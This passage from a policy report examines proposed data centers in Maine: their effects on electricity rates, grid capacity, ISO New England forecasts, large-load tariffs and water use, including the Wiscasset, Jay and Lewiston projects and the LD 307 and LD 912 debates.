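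Households benefited less. The effect on residential prices alone was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Businesses accounted for most of the growth, and utilities tended to divide costs in ways that favored large customers. This qualification matters for Maine, where the argument was largely about household bills.

The data also end too early to settle the question, because they include none of PJM's first very expensive capacity year, which began in June 2025. The study didn't separate data centers from other kinds of growth, and with only 48 states to compare, it couldn't account for local details such as the way Maine buys its standard offer a year at a time.

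The finding probably applies fairly well to Maine's delivery charges, since CMP and Versant are also replacing old equipment and more sales would help pay for it. It applies less well to supply charges, because gas plants already set New England's power prices, and extra demand on a cold winter day, when gas is scarce, could be expensive for everybody.

Other studies are broadly consistent with this. DeCourcey and Saraswat, in an analysis for the Edison Electric Institute, the trade group of investor-owned utilities, found that data centers had generally not raised retail rates except in parts of PJM. At the local level, however, *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in retail rates in a group of US counties after their first data center arrived.

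The Maine Monitor reported that US Interior Secretary Doug Burgum used a much cruder comparison to defend data centers, telling *Fox & Friends* that Hawaii and Maine had the highest electricity prices and no data center activity. Maine's prices are high for other reasons, so they don't show how much a data center would add to other customers' bills.

### Special contracts

Data centers often negotiate their own rates with a utility, in what regulators call special contracts, instead of paying its published rates. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025) examines how these deals can leave other customers paying part of the bill. The two Harvard Law School researchers drew on about 40 state regulatory proceedings, according to Latitude Media's *Who's really paying AI's power bill*.

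A utility may offer a discount to attract a data center, partly because it earns a return on whatever it builds to serve one. If the discounted price is less than the cost of service, the utility can try to recover the difference from customers who can't switch to another company. State commissions generally have to approve the contract, but they may face political pressure to do so, and estimating the cost of serving a single customer involves a lot of judgment.

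Key terms of special contracts are often confidential, so consumer advocates can't tell whether the data center is covering its costs, and it is hard to say how much money has been shifted to other customers' bills. Martin and Peskoe make a strong case that the system allows this shifting, but that case doesn't measure the effect on bills. Some special contracts may well leave other customers better off.

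Utilities in Maine have less room to give a data center a hidden discount than those in states where one utility both produces and delivers the power. CMP or Versant could discount delivery, but a separate supplier would provide the electricity. Delivery is still a large part of what Mainers pay, and a Maine utility that wanted new business would have the same incentive to offer a good deal as utilities in those states.

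### What Maine lawmakers heard about protecting customers

In April 2025, the Public Advocate's office told lawmakers that AI data centers were very unlikely to come to Maine because power there was so expensive. That was a reasonable guess, since electricity is one of a data center's biggest running costs and developers had mostly chosen states with cheaper power.

But developers will accept high prices if they can get power quickly. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) describes data centers as relatively insensitive to price. By December 2025, developers had proposed projects of more than 20 MW in Lewiston and at Loring, though none were as large as the giant campuses in Virginia or Texas.

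Central Maine Power (CMP), the state's largest utility, supported LD 307 at its hearing on February 5, 2026. Speaking for the company, Bowman (2026) said in *Testimony in Support of LD 307* that early planning was essential to protect ratepayers. Bowman wanted the proposed council to examine which upgrades data centers would need and to avoid "unintended cost or reliability impacts for existing customers". The testimony did not propose a rule for who should pay. CMP would earn a return on many of those upgrades, so lawmakers had good reason to want others on the council.

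The Natural Resources Council of Maine asked lawmakers to treat AI data centers as a separate class of customer, as Minnesota had begun to do (Shapiro, 2026, *Testimony in Support of LD 307*). Utilities already divide customers into classes, such as homes and factories, and charge each class according to what it costs to serve. A Minnesota law requires state regulators to create a class for very large customers so that other customers pay none of the cost of serving data centers.

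Some data center companies object that this singles them out unfairly, and that the new infrastructure they help pay for will benefit everyone. McHale and Wiseman answer that the law allows different rates for customers who cause different costs. That seems right, although a separate rate class still needs a sensible size threshold. Indiana Michigan Power's starts at 70 MW for one site, or 150 MW for a company's sites combined. A similar threshold in Maine would have missed the 24 MW Lewiston proposal and the plan at Loring.

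A separate class says who the rules apply to. The details go into a large-load tariff, a public set of rates and conditions for big customers. New Mexico's commission surveyed ways of dealing with stranded costs and concluded that these tariffs offer the strongest protection available. It gives a Maryland bill as an example. The bill died in committee, but its terms closely resemble those that regulators have approved elsewhere:

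- The customer signs up for at least 20 years, on top of a start-up period of no more than four years.
- It pays for at least 90 percent of the power capacity it reserved, even if it uses less.
- It provides a guarantee worth half of its minimum payments over the whole contract, unless its finances are very strong.
- If it leaves after the tenth year, it pays an exit fee equal to ten years of minimum charges.

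Under the 90 percent rule, a company that reserved 50 MW and used only 20 would still pay delivery charges on 45. Terms like these would have prevented most of the damage in the closure example above. They also discourage speculative projects, because a developer has to risk its own money before the utility starts building.

Shapiro also wanted developers to pay for the grid upgrades needed to connect their projects, and to show in advance how a project would affect other customers' bills. That would address much of the cost of new wires. Wholesale market costs are harder to address, because Maine's PUC can't set a separate regional capacity price for data centers.

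One way to limit the effect on other customers' bills is for data centers to add new power supply. Shapiro proposed that all their electricity come from new renewable sources, on-site or elsewhere. This would add supply and could hold prices down. But if a data center runs all night and pays for a solar farm that produces as much electricity as it uses over a year, other plants still have to serve it after dark. Monitoring Analytics has a stricter proposal for PJM, under which the new supply should roughly match the data center's location and hours of use.

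Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. Bowring told Utility Dive that the companies could not keep that promise under PJM's current rules, and that PJM should hold a separate auction for data centers that don't bring their own power. Under this plan, those data centers would sign 15-year contracts with new power plants, and other customers would not have to pay if a project fell through.

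Flexible demand could be cheaper. A data center might pause some of its computing, or switch to batteries, during the few hours a year when the grid is under most strain. It would then add little to the peak that determines how much capacity the region has to buy, while still helping to pay for the wires the rest of the year. Shapiro recommended this too. Flexibility suits training an AI model better than answering users' questions, since training can sometimes wait until the next morning. The utility would also need a contract that lets it cut the power if the data center doesn't reduce its use when asked.

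The Natural Resources Council of Maine thought the state could insist on such conditions and still attract developers. Shapiro called it "a buyers' market", with technology companies elsewhere willing to pay far more than the usual price for energy. Ten months earlier, the Public Advocate's office had assumed the opposite, that few projects would come to Maine. On either view, strict terms would drive away few good projects.

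## Could the grid have supplied the proposed data centers?

New England had enough power plants to supply the 24 MW data center proposed in Lewiston and the 82 MW one proposed in Jay. The much larger data center that a developer wanted to build in Wiscasset, on the coast, would have used about 7,500 GWh a year, equal to 60 percent of what Maine's power plants generate. Nobody had established that the power lines could carry that much electricity.

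The grid can supply a data center only if the region has enough generation at peak demand and the lines near the site have enough spare capacity to deliver the power. A region with surplus generation can still be unable to serve a particular town. A developer explored building a 50 to 200 MW data center near Houlton, in northern Maine, but dropped the idea before filing any applications. The head of the local development agency said in The County's *Developer scraps idea for southern Aroostook data center* that the area's energy infrastructure couldn't support the project on the developer's schedule.

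### The hottest and coldest days

New England's demand for electricity peaks on hot summer evenings, when air conditioners are running and solar output is falling. ISO New England's *New England power system prepared for summer heat* (2026) forecast a peak of 25,228 MW in normal weather and 26,473 MW in hotter weather, with 28,717 MW of resources available. That left a margin of about 2,200 MW in the hotter case. The data centers proposed for Lewiston and Jay would together have used 106 MW, less than 5 percent of that margin.

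The grid has less spare capacity than it appears to, because power plants break down and the operator has to keep some in reserve in case another one fails. On June 24, 2025, demand reached 26,586 MW, about 1,500 MW below the 2006 record, yet the region still had a capacity deficiency, according to ISO New England's *Grid remains reliable as June heat wave brings highest peak* (2025). Operators balanced supply and demand using procedures prepared for such days. Another 100 MW of demand would have made that slightly harder, and another 850 MW could have made it much harder.

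In winter, the main concern is fuel. ISO New England's *New England Expected To Have Sufficient Electricity Supplies This Winter* (2026) forecasts peak demand of 21,457 MW in extreme cold, against more than 30,000 MW of capacity. But many of the region's power plants burn natural gas, and in a cold snap they compete with home heating for limited pipeline space, so a working plant can be left without fuel. For the winter of 2026–27, ISO New England's modeling found no shortage risk above the limit the operator has set.

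Maine's peak load is roughly 2,000 MW, and most of the growth ahead is unrelated to data centers. In *Regional Electric Peak Load Forecasts for Maine*, a study for the Public Advocate, Takahashi, Carlson and colleagues (2026) expect electric heating to add about 964 MW to the state's winter peak by 2033 in their middle scenario. That is nearly twelve times the load of the proposed Jay data center. Northern and central Maine already peak in winter, and the southeast should follow around 2028. Power lines that have enough spare capacity for a data center today may need it for heat pumps in 2033.

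### What ISO New England expects

In 2026, ISO New England included data centers and other large loads in its ten-year forecast for the first time. *Final Draft 2026 Large Load Forecast* (Rojo, 2026) counts only projects with a planned size of at least 20 MW, the same figure as in LD 307, and a formal agreement with a utility to study the connection.

The forecasters then reduce the size of each project in their forecast, because developers often build less than they announce or build nothing at all. They count a project that has only signed a study agreement at 60 percent of its stated size. This rises to 70 percent once the study is complete, 80 percent with a construction agreement and 90 percent once the site is running. They make further cuts for projects that keep changing size or need major grid upgrades. They also multiply the figure for data centers by 70 percent, because data centers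 seldom use all the power they request. In Rojo's example, a 500 MW data center with a finished study but an unstable plan and expensive upgrades counts as 175 MW.

Only two projects in New England qualified for the large-load forecast: a 200 MW data center in northeastern Massachusetts and an 85 MW electrification project in Connecticut. In *ISO-NE establishes forecast framework for data centers, other ‘large loads’* (2026), ISO New England expects them to add about 110 MW to the region's peaks in the 2030s and 130 MW in the 2040s. They would use around 800 GWh a year in the early 2030s, less than 1 percent of the 117,744 GWh that ISO New England reports for the region in 2025.

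No project in Maine was on the list. The Jay data center was large enough to be included, so presumably its developers had not signed a study agreement, or didn't expect to need one because they would reuse the mill's connection. Even if listed, it would have added only about 34 MW to the forecast under the standard factors (82 MW × 60% × 70%).

Melissa Winne of ISO New England presented these results to the Maine Data Center Advisory Council on July 9. In *Planning for Large Loads in New England*, Winne (2026) wrote that large loads were "not yet a major driver of load growth in New England". That is reassuring about the next few years, but the method excludes any project that hasn't reached a formal study, however large, and the Wiscasset request never reached one. The forecast is therefore a poor guide to what developers might ask for, though it is a decent guide to what New England will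 probably have to supply.

In Maine's far north, most of Aroostook County, including Limestone and Houlton, connects to New Brunswick's grid and has no direct link to New England's, so spare power plants in Connecticut wouldn't necessarily help a data center in that area.

### How a data center gets connected

A developer starts with the local utility, which must consider a request even if it dislikes the project. News From The States quotes a spokesman for Eversource, a large utility in southern New England, as saying, "We are obligated to respond to all proposals from developers."

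The utility then carries out a system impact study. Engineers model the network with the new load and check whether any equipment would overload or the voltage would drop too far, including when an important line is out of service. At Eversource, the regional operator reviews the study's scope beforehand and the results afterward. The operator must also approve any change to the transmission system. If the study finds a problem, the developer has to wait for upgrades (and perhaps pay for them), shrink the project or go elsewhere.

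Mills pointed out in her veto message (State of Maine, 2026) that data centers would have to meet federal and state connection requirements with or without LD 307. This is a good answer to the fear that a new data center could suddenly connect to the grid and cause local blackouts.

It is weaker evidence on whether those requirements were good enough. The Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), a nonprofit organization of grid specialists, concluded in June that the requirements were inadequate. Utilities have traditionally connected new customers of any size on their own, but ESIG (2026) argues that they need to share more data and modeling with regional operators when the customers are very large. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid, was still working on standards for large loads.

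Celina Cunningham, Maine's acting energy commissioner, told the Maine Data Center Advisory Council on July 9 that falling industrial demand had left underused grid equipment at old mill sites. The Jay developers planned to use the mill's existing electrical infrastructure, which Mills thought would spare other customers the cost of upgrades. Sanford's developers told lawmakers that their campus would generate its own power and could be completely isolated from the grid, the Sun Journal reported.

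LiquidCool planned to open at Loring with the 2 MW already in the building, according to Route Fifty's *As data centers look to rural New England, Maine considers a moratorium* (2026). For the next 24 MW, it had a "will-serve" agreement in which Versant undertook to supply the site. But Versant doesn't generate electricity, so the power would have to come from another supplier. New Brunswick Power said it had no supply agreement with the project, according to Inside Climate News' *Maine’s First Major Data Center Project Touts Green Innovation*. Philip Bartlett, then chair of Maine's PUC, told the outlet that data centers around the country tend to produce "a lot of PR statements before real commitments and contracts".

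### Steady loads and sudden swings

Most customers use less electricity at night, but a data center's use barely changes. ISO New England assumes that a typical data center draws 85 percent of its maximum load in the middle of the day and 80 percent the rest of the time, with a small drop on weekends. That makes its demand easy to predict, but it also means the data center draws nearly its full load whenever everyone else's demand peaks.

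Constant use is a particular problem in a long cold spell, when the region has to make its fuel last. A 24 MW data center running at full capacity would use about 8,000 MWh over two weeks, mostly outside the peak hours that planners traditionally worry about. In April 2025, the Maine Department of Energy Resources, then called the Governor's Energy Office, warned in testimony that data centers tend to need uninterrupted power all year, which could increase the risk of energy shortages in winter.

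AI training can also disturb the grid. Thousands of chips calculate in step, then pause together to exchange results, so a big training site's demand can jump or fall within seconds. Generators have to match demand continuously. If they can't keep up, voltage and frequency drift from their normal levels, and equipment can shut off to protect itself.

Ian Hoffman of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory told the Advisory Council on July 9 that these swings can threaten grid stability at some larger data centers. Mid-sized ones, which mostly handle a mixture of work, may not have the problem. Location also matters, because a strong transmission line near a city tolerates bigger swings than a weak rural one. By Hoffman's account, the Lewiston proposal was unlikely to cause serious problems. He also said that large sites can help the grid by cutting their use even modestly at peak times.

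On June 18, 2026, federal regulators at FERC ordered ISO New England to justify its existing rules for large customers or propose new ones. ISO New England's *Informational Report* (2026), its reply on resource adequacy, describes the region's reserves as healthy but proposes that new large loads "bring their own" new generation. A data center could connect before that generation was ready if it accepted interruptions when the grid was short of power. The capacity market would stop buying power plant capacity on behalf of such customers.

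If it works, this would directly address the risk of a sudden shortage. One Advisory Council member pointed out that new generation can take about five years to build, while data centers may want to open in 18 months. So a company could spend years on interruptible power, which wouldn't suit a service that has to run continuously.

ISO New England filed its first set of changes on November 13 and expects to file the detailed rules on generation in 2027, according to its *Large Loads Integration Key Project*. LD 307's pause would have covered much of that period. The bill's supporters couldn't have planned that overlap, since FERC issued its order two months after the vote, but it helps their case for waiting.

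### 856 MW in Wiscasset

The developer's emails with Wiscasset officials, which became public in August 2026 when a nondisclosure agreement expired, include a figure of around 7,500 GWh a year for the data center's electricity use. Averaged over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is 856 MW. The site was next to the former Maine Yankee nuclear plant, whose reactor had a capacity of 860 MW, according to Baxtel's *Maine Yankee Nuclear DC*. The data center would have needed nearly all the electricity that reactor could produce running continuously.

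Its maximum draw would have been higher than its average of 856 MW. If that average was 80 percent of the maximum, it would have needed a connection of about 1,070 MW.

The figure of 60 percent appears twice in the papers, with different meanings. In the Boothbay Register's *Unredacted NDA names Wiscasset’s data center inquirer* (2026), Wiscasset's economic development director, Aaron Chrostowsky, compares the requested 7,500 GWh with Maine's "net generating capacity" of 12,500 GWh in 2023. The second figure is the amount the plants generated, since capacity is measured in megawatts, but the request is indeed 60 percent of it.

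Todd Griset, a lawyer advising the town, instead called it about 60 percent of the state's electricity *usage*, which is a little low. Mainers use roughly 11,000 to 12,000 GWh a year, somewhat less than the state generates, so the data center would have equaled about 65 percent of usage. Griset may have carried over the earlier figure.

Maine shares a grid with most of New England, so it wouldn't have had to supply the data center from its own plants. The request equaled 6.4 percent of the region's annual electricity use, but at peak it would have taken 856 MW of the roughly 2,200 MW left over on a hot summer day, before allowing for breakdowns and reserves. The region might have had enough power in most years, but relying on that without new generation would have been reckless.

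Nobody knew whether the transmission lines could carry the project's load either. Fred Robinson, the developer, told the town that a preliminary in-house study had found sufficient transmission capacity, but in the same exchange admitted not yet knowing whether the site or the lines were adequate. Griset thought the existing lines probably couldn't support the full project. Upgrades were under way for New England Clean Energy Connect, a line that brings hydropower from Quebec, but other buyers had already contracted for most or all of its capacity.

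Robinson's optimism had some basis, since the site had a connection built for a large reactor. But a line that once carried power out of Wiscasset doesn't guarantee that enough power can reach the town now. Griset conceded that a first phase might fit on the existing grid, and Robinson was willing to build in stages and pay for upgrades. A full study by the utility and ISO New England could have determined the size of that first phase, but public opposition ended the project before one was done.

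### Millinocket and the law of 2025

Almost a year before LD 307, Maine passed a law about data centers taking too much power. It concerned the former Great Northern Paper mill in Millinocket, where hydropower once ran the paper machines. A local nonprofit, Our Katahdin, bought the site in 2017 and renamed it One North.

A company that sells electricity to its neighbors would normally be regulated as a utility, but Maine law exempted some generators that supply customers on the same site or next door. Curry (2025) explained in *Testimony of Senator Chip Curry introducing LD 912* that this exemption covered the old mill. Tenants there could buy cheap hydropower directly, without using the public grid.

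In *Testimony to Joint Legislative Committee EUT*, Flynn (2025) told lawmakers on One North's behalf that scouting by large data center brokers and developers had increased significantly over the past eighteen months. Many wanted as much power as they could buy. Flynn feared that they would leave none for a planned salmon farm with 85 jobs and a biofuel plant with 45. Millinocket, which had depended on one paper company and had lost half its population since 2008, did not want to become dependent on one data center.

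LD 912 became Public Law 2025, chapter 85. According to the Maine Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2025), a private supplier using the exception may devote no more than 25 percent of its nameplate capacity to data centers on the site. The supplier must also be on ISO New England's system and in a municipality north of Chester, an area that includes Millinocket.

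The 25 percent cap applies to a plant's nameplate capacity, the most its equipment is designed to produce, so data centers could take more than a quarter of what the plant actually produces. A 40 MW hydropower plant, for example, could supply them with up to 10 MW. If low river flows for part of the year reduced the plant's average output to 20 MW, those 10 MW would be half of what it produced.

Lawmakers passed LD 912 as an emergency measure because Maine laws otherwise take effect 90 days after the legislature adjourns. According to BillTrack50's *ME LD912* (2025), the bill's preamble said it was needed immediately to keep local generation from being "monopolized" by data centers. A developer could have signed a contract for all the power during the 90-day wait. The bill received the two-thirds vote in each chamber that emergency measures require. Mills signed it on May 23, 2025, and it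 took effect the same day.

In testimony published by the Maine Legislature, an industrial energy users' group asked why the state should limit what private companies could agree between themselves. The Governor's Energy Office was neutral, but hesitated to set a statewide precedent while the technology and the rules were changing so quickly. The geographical limit partly addressed that concern.

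LD 912 was narrower than LD 307 in almost every respect. It protected cheap power at one kind of site, and it allowed data centers. The two bills defined a data center in nearly the same words and shared some supporters. Representative Melanie Sachs, who later sponsored LD 307, voted for LD 912 in a committee that backed it 12 to 1, according to FastDemocracy's *An Act To Address The Use Of Electricity By Data Centers* (2025). Representative Steven Foster, a Dexter Republican who became one of LD 307's main opponents, also voted for LD 912.

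### Would Maine have seen data centers as large as other states'?

Foster said in March 2026 that any data centers in Maine would be smaller than those being built elsewhere, Budion reported. He argued that the fear people had stoked about an AI data center in Maine was "contrary to reality".

The table shows the annual energy each proposed data center would use at a constant draw, as a share of the 12,500 GWh that Maine generated in 2023.

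| Proposal | Power | Energy per year | Share of Maine's generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limestone (Loring), at opening | 2 MW | 18 GWh | 0.1% |
| Lewiston | 24 MW | 210 GWh | 1.7% |
| Limestone, if fully expanded | 50 MW | 438 GWh | 3.5% |
| Jay | 82 MW | 718 GWh | 5.7% |
| Houlton area | 50 to 200 MW | 438 to 1,752 GWh | 3.5% to 14% |
| Wiscasset | 856 MW on average | 7,500 GWh | 60% |

The data centers proposed for Lewiston, Limestone and Jay fit Foster's description. All three are below 100 MW, the size at which hyperscale sites usually start. Tony McDonald, the Jay developer, made the same distinction to the Sun Journal, complaining that a modest project was "getting caught up in this big dragnet".

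The Wiscasset proposal does not fit Foster's view, because it was about 36 times the size of the Lewiston proposal and would have been a very large data center in any state. The Houlton proposal could have reached hyperscale too. Foster might reply that neither got beyond early talks, and that Houlton's failed partly because the grid was inadequate, as he would expect. Hoffman's list of deterrents supports Foster: expensive power, long distances to fiber cables and big cities, and slow connections. But Hoffman also listed a cold climate, relatively cheap land and plenty of water as reasons developers might come.

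Foster was probably right about what Maine would build in the next few years, but wrong to treat the larger projects as imaginary, because developers had asked about them. Data centers smaller than Virginia's largest can also matter in Maine, where the Jay project alone would have added about 4 percent to the state's 2,000 MW peak.

His argument works better against the bill's threshold than against having a moratorium at all. A moratorium starting at 100 MW would have stopped the Wiscasset project and the larger versions of the Houlton plan, where the doubts about the grid were serious, and let the Jay and Lewiston projects go through the ordinary connection process.

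## How much water would data centers have used in Maine?

A 20 MW data center could use about 27,000 to 330,000 gallons of water a day, depending mainly on how it is cooled. The developers in Lewiston and Limestone said their cooling systems would use little or no water, and the developer in Jay expected to use far less than the old paper mill had. Sanford's data center might have needed 500,000 gallons a day from the local water district. Wiscasset's could have needed millions, but residents never got a figure.

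### How data centers get rid of heat

A data center's water use depends largely on its outdoor cooling equipment. Chips fail if their heat builds up, so air or a liquid carries the heat away from the servers, and the outdoor equipment releases it into the air, a river or the sea.

In evaporative cooling, warm water runs through a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates and carries away heat. This method is cheap and uses relatively little electricity, but the operator has to keep replacing the lost water. Minerals also build up in the remaining water, so the operator regularly drains some of it and adds fresh water.

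Dry cooling works like a car radiator. Fans blow outdoor air over pipes of hot liquid. The liquid stays inside the pipes, so dry cooling uses hardly any water, but it uses more electricity, especially in hot weather.

A once-through cooling system pumps in water from a river or the sea, runs it past hot equipment and returns it warmer. Power stations have long used this method. State officials gave the Maine Data Center Advisory Council a list of large water users at its June 23 meeting on environmental effects. The Wyman power station, on the coast in Yarmouth, had the largest discharge on the list, at 543 million gallons a day. The other 15 facilities, mostly paper mills and fish farms, discharged about 359 million gallons a day combined.

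Nearly all of the water Wyman withdraws goes back to the sea. Water withdrawn is what a facility takes from a source, while water consumed is the part it doesn't return, usually because it has evaporated. A cooling tower withdraws far less than a once-through system of the same size but consumes most of what it takes.

Developers often promise a "closed loop", which can mislead people. The liquid that runs past the servers stays in a sealed circuit, but it passes its heat to separate outdoor equipment, which may well be a cooling tower. A data center committee in New York's Town of Lysander (2026) had to explain this again in July because it had not made it clear at an earlier presentation.

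### Water for a 20 MW site

Juliet Homer told the Advisory Council on June 23 that data centers use between 0.5 million and 6 million gallons of water a year for every megawatt of computing capacity. Air-cooled sites are near the bottom of that range, and those with evaporative cooling are near the top. The table applies both ends of the range to a site with 20 MW of computing capacity and uses a common US estimate of about 300 gallons a day per household.

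| | Air-cooled | Evaporative |
|---|---|---|
| Water per year | 10 million gallons | 120 million gallons |
| Average per day | 27,400 gallons | 329,000 gallons |
| Equivalent households | About 90 | About 1,100 |

The evaporative figure of 329,000 gallons a day is probably too high for a well-run site. Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.67 kWh of heat. A site that draws 20 MW all day produces 480,000 kWh of heat, so it would have to evaporate about 720,000 liters, or 190,000 gallons. The rest would be water that the operator drains from the towers, and an efficient operator would drain less.

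Most data centers also use much less than the top of the range. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated that US data centers consumed an average of 0.38 liters of water on site per kilowatt-hour in 2023. At that rate, a 20 MW site would consume about 48,000 gallons a day.

A yearly average can still hide a problem for the town that supplies the water. Ren (2026) told Vermont lawmakers in *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers* that on-site cooling water comes mainly from public water systems. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) finds that data centers' water use is very uneven through the year. Cooling towers need the most water in hot weather, when residents are also watering their gardens, and a water district has to build pipes and pumps for the day of highest demand.

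### Saving water by using more electricity

Ian Hoffman told the Maine Data Center Advisory Council on July 9 that the industry was moving toward closed-loop systems, which need less water but more electricity. Generating that electricity also uses water, since gas and nuclear plants need it for cooling and hydropower reservoirs lose it to evaporation. This indirect use is about 12 times what data centers consume on site, according to ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), using figures from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

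Dry cooling would shift some water use to power plants if it required more electricity. Suppose it raised the 20 MW site's electricity use by 10 percent, or 17,520 MWh a year. Power plants would then consume another 21 million gallons of water, at the national average of 4.52 liters per kWh. The site itself would save 110 million gallons, for a net saving of about 89 million.

The extra electricity matters more than the extra water. It would be enough for about 2,650 Maine households, and the site would need much of it on hot days, when New England's grid has the least spare capacity. Using more electricity to save water is easier in Maine than it would be in Arizona, because cold air provides most of the cooling for much of the year. But Homer's slides describe dry cooling as possible but not commonly used, so lawmakers couldn't assume that every developer would choose it.

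### What the developers planned

Lewiston's 24 MW project would have had "efficient cooling systems in a closed loop", according to its spokesman, Greg Mitchell. City staff and the developers had agreed that it must not harm water quality or supply. In a memo attached to Lewiston City Council's *Order, Approving the Joint Development Agreement with MillCompute LLC* (2025), economic development director Nate Libby wrote that the project met this goal, but he didn't say how much water it would use. By Homer's range, it would have used between 33,000 and 395,000 gallons a day. Mitchell's description suggests a figure near the low end, though a closed loop indoors doesn't guarantee that.

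LiquidCool planned to cool its servers in Limestone by submerging them in a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity. The company said this would "eliminate" water consumption for cooling, according to The County's *How the technology at Maine’s 1st AI data center will work*. The company also said water heaters connected to the servers would recapture 90 percent of the waste heat, perhaps for drying crops in the other half of the warehouse.

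The claim about water is plausible, since the site could use fans or sell its heat instead of running a cooling tower. But Inside Climate News reported that Limestone was to be the first large-scale data center built entirely around the company's technology, so nobody had measured how the technology performed at that size. Finding a use for the heat would also get harder as the site grew.

In Jay, developer Tony McDonald said the data center would use far less water than the Androscoggin Mill had. That is almost certainly true. The June 23 list gives the mill's discharge as 26 million gallons a day, and the mill would have withdrawn somewhat more. By Homer's range, an 82 MW data center would use between 112,000 and 1.35 million gallons a day, at most about 5 percent of the mill's discharge.

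The data center compares less favorably with the mill if only consumed water is counted, because a paper mill returns most of its water to the river. If the Jay mill lost a tenth of what it took in, it consumed about 2.9 million gallons a day. A data center with inefficient cooling towers could consume almost half as much, while one with dry cooling would consume a small fraction of that. In her veto letter, Governor Mills counted the reuse of the mill's water infrastructure in the project's favor, but that reuse doesn't determine how much water the data center would evaporate.

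The clearest public estimate came from Sanford, where water district superintendent David Parent said in February 2026 that the proposed data center could use 300,000 to 500,000 gallons a day. Parent said the district could easily supply that much because daily use had dropped by more than a million gallons since the early 2000s. "We'd like to sell them some water," he added. As with an electric utility, a big new customer could help cover the district's fixed costs.

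### Wiscasset's public supply

People near Wiscasset had much more reason to worry. Sam Godin, a lineman from neighboring Westport, wanted to know how the project would get cooling water and filed public records requests (Patten, 2025, *Will a "Vampire" Suck all the Energy Out of the Midcoast?*). According to The Maine Monitor's *How a data center derailed $240,000 for affordable housing in rural Maine*, the town had signed a nondisclosure agreement that kept the project's water and electricity needs from the public. The papers the town later released included an electricity figure, but the Boothbay Register reported no figure for water.

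At the national average rate of water use, the project would have used about 2 million gallons a day on site for its 7,500 GWh a year. The town's roughly 4,000 residents would use about a fifth of that at home if each used 100 gallons a day. Even at the bottom of Homer's range, the data center would have needed about 1.2 million gallons a day, and using cooling towers throughout could have required several times more.

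According to a town report quoted in *The War Between Central Management and Constitutional Home Rule Heats Up*, Andersen's blog post opposing the project, the local water district believed it had plenty of water for the future. But the report also noted that new development and a request from the neighboring town of Edgecomb to connect raised important issues. If Edgecomb's request raised concerns, it's hard to believe the district was ready for a customer several times the size of Wiscasset.

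The developer might have avoided using the town's drinking water by cooling the data center with salt water from the Back River, the tidal channel beside the site. It would have needed permission to discharge the warmed water back into the river.

### How much of the worry came from other states?

Most of the concern about water was based on data centers in other states. In her veto letter, Mills cited what massive data centers had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states. Emily Carey Perez de Alejo, who runs the Maine group Defend Our Health, told The Maine Monitor that drinking water taps elsewhere were "running dry". Lewiston's city administrator, Bryan Kaenrath, said news about large data centers elsewhere had spooked residents, even though the local proposal was fairly small, according to The Maine Monitor's *The secretive plan for a Maine data center collapsed in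 6 days*.

Data centers can use a large share of a small city's water. The best example the Advisory Council saw was The Dalles, Oregon, where Google's data centers used 434 million gallons in 2024, an average of 1.19 million a day and 32 percent of the city's total demand. Homer estimated that their summer peak could be 1.8 to 2.4 million gallons a day.

The Dalles was a useful warning for Wiscasset, but it is a poor guide to the much smaller projects in Lewiston and Limestone. A project's location matters as well as its size. The Pacific Institute (2026), a water research group, finds that data centers are spreading into rural and water-scarce parts of the country. Maine is rural but usually has plenty of water, though wells and small streams can run low in a dry summer.

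Sarah Demarest, who helped organize the opposition in Lewiston, remembered holding her breath on the bridge over the Androscoggin because the river smelled so bad. She saw the data center as a step backward after decades of cleanup. She worried more about pollution than about how much water the data center would use, and state law already covered much of her concern.

### Which state permits already applied?

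The Advisory Council spent much of its June 23 meeting on existing rules. A data center that took its own water from a river or a well, or discharged used water, would have faced several of them:

- **Rivers and lakes:** Withdrawals have to leave enough water to protect aquatic life, with limits that vary by season. Extra restrictions start above 2 million gallons a day.
- **Wells near sensitive places:** A well within 500 feet of a stream, pond, wetland or somebody else's water supply well needs a permit if it pumps 50,000 gallons in a day or 75,000 in a week.
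- **Other wells:** The thresholds rise to 144,000 gallons in a day or 216,000 in a week.
- **Discharges to a river:** The operator needs a license, which can limit temperature as well as chemicals. The review takes 210 to 270 days and includes 30 days for public comment on the draft.
- **Discharges to a sewer:** The operator needs an agreement to treat industrial wastewater before sending it to the treatment plant.

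The discharge rules matter because cooling water can contain copper, zinc, chlorine and other substances that operators add to prevent corrosion and kill microbes. In 2032, Maine will also ban PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, from the fluids used to cool submerged servers. LiquidCool's fluid is oil-based, so the ban may not affect it.

Some projects would have fallen below the thresholds. The air-cooled site in the example above uses about 192,000 gallons a week, so it could pump all its water from a well away from sensitive places without a groundwater permit. Even at the top of Homer's range, Jay's project would have stayed below the 2 million gallons a day that trigger extra restrictions on river withdrawals.

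The rules left a bigger gap for data centers that buy public water. The water district withdraws the water, so the withdrawal rules apply to it and not to the data center. The PUC oversees regulated water utilities, but none of the permits that officials described would have required a data center to use dry cooling or limited how much public water it could evaporate.

Another permit, under the Site Location of Development Act, covers groundwater, noise, lighting and wildlife. It applies to projects that disturb more than 20 acres or create more than three acres of pavement, buildings and other hard surfaces. A data center in an old mill might not reach either threshold. Members of the public asked whether data centers should trigger this review automatically.

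Advisory Council members thought existing laws would address many aspects of data center development. They suggested clarifying the permit process and considering requirements for water consumption, cooling fluids and noise, but some wanted to confirm that existing laws left a gap before the state added more rules. Others thought industry-specific rules might help, given recent cuts to federal environmental protections. Staff at the Department of Environmental Protection replied that Maine has its own legal definition of the waters it protects, which stays the same when the federal definition is narrowed.

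### Noise and backup generators

Saving water can make a data center louder, because dry cooling relies on large fans that may run day and night. Operators can reduce the noise with walls, enclosures and distance from homes. The state can set noise limits, including for infrasound, which is too low-pitched for people to hear. But a project that doesn't need a site permit may face only local zoning rules. LiquidCool said its system would be nearly silent because it has no server fans, though any outdoor fans would still make noise.

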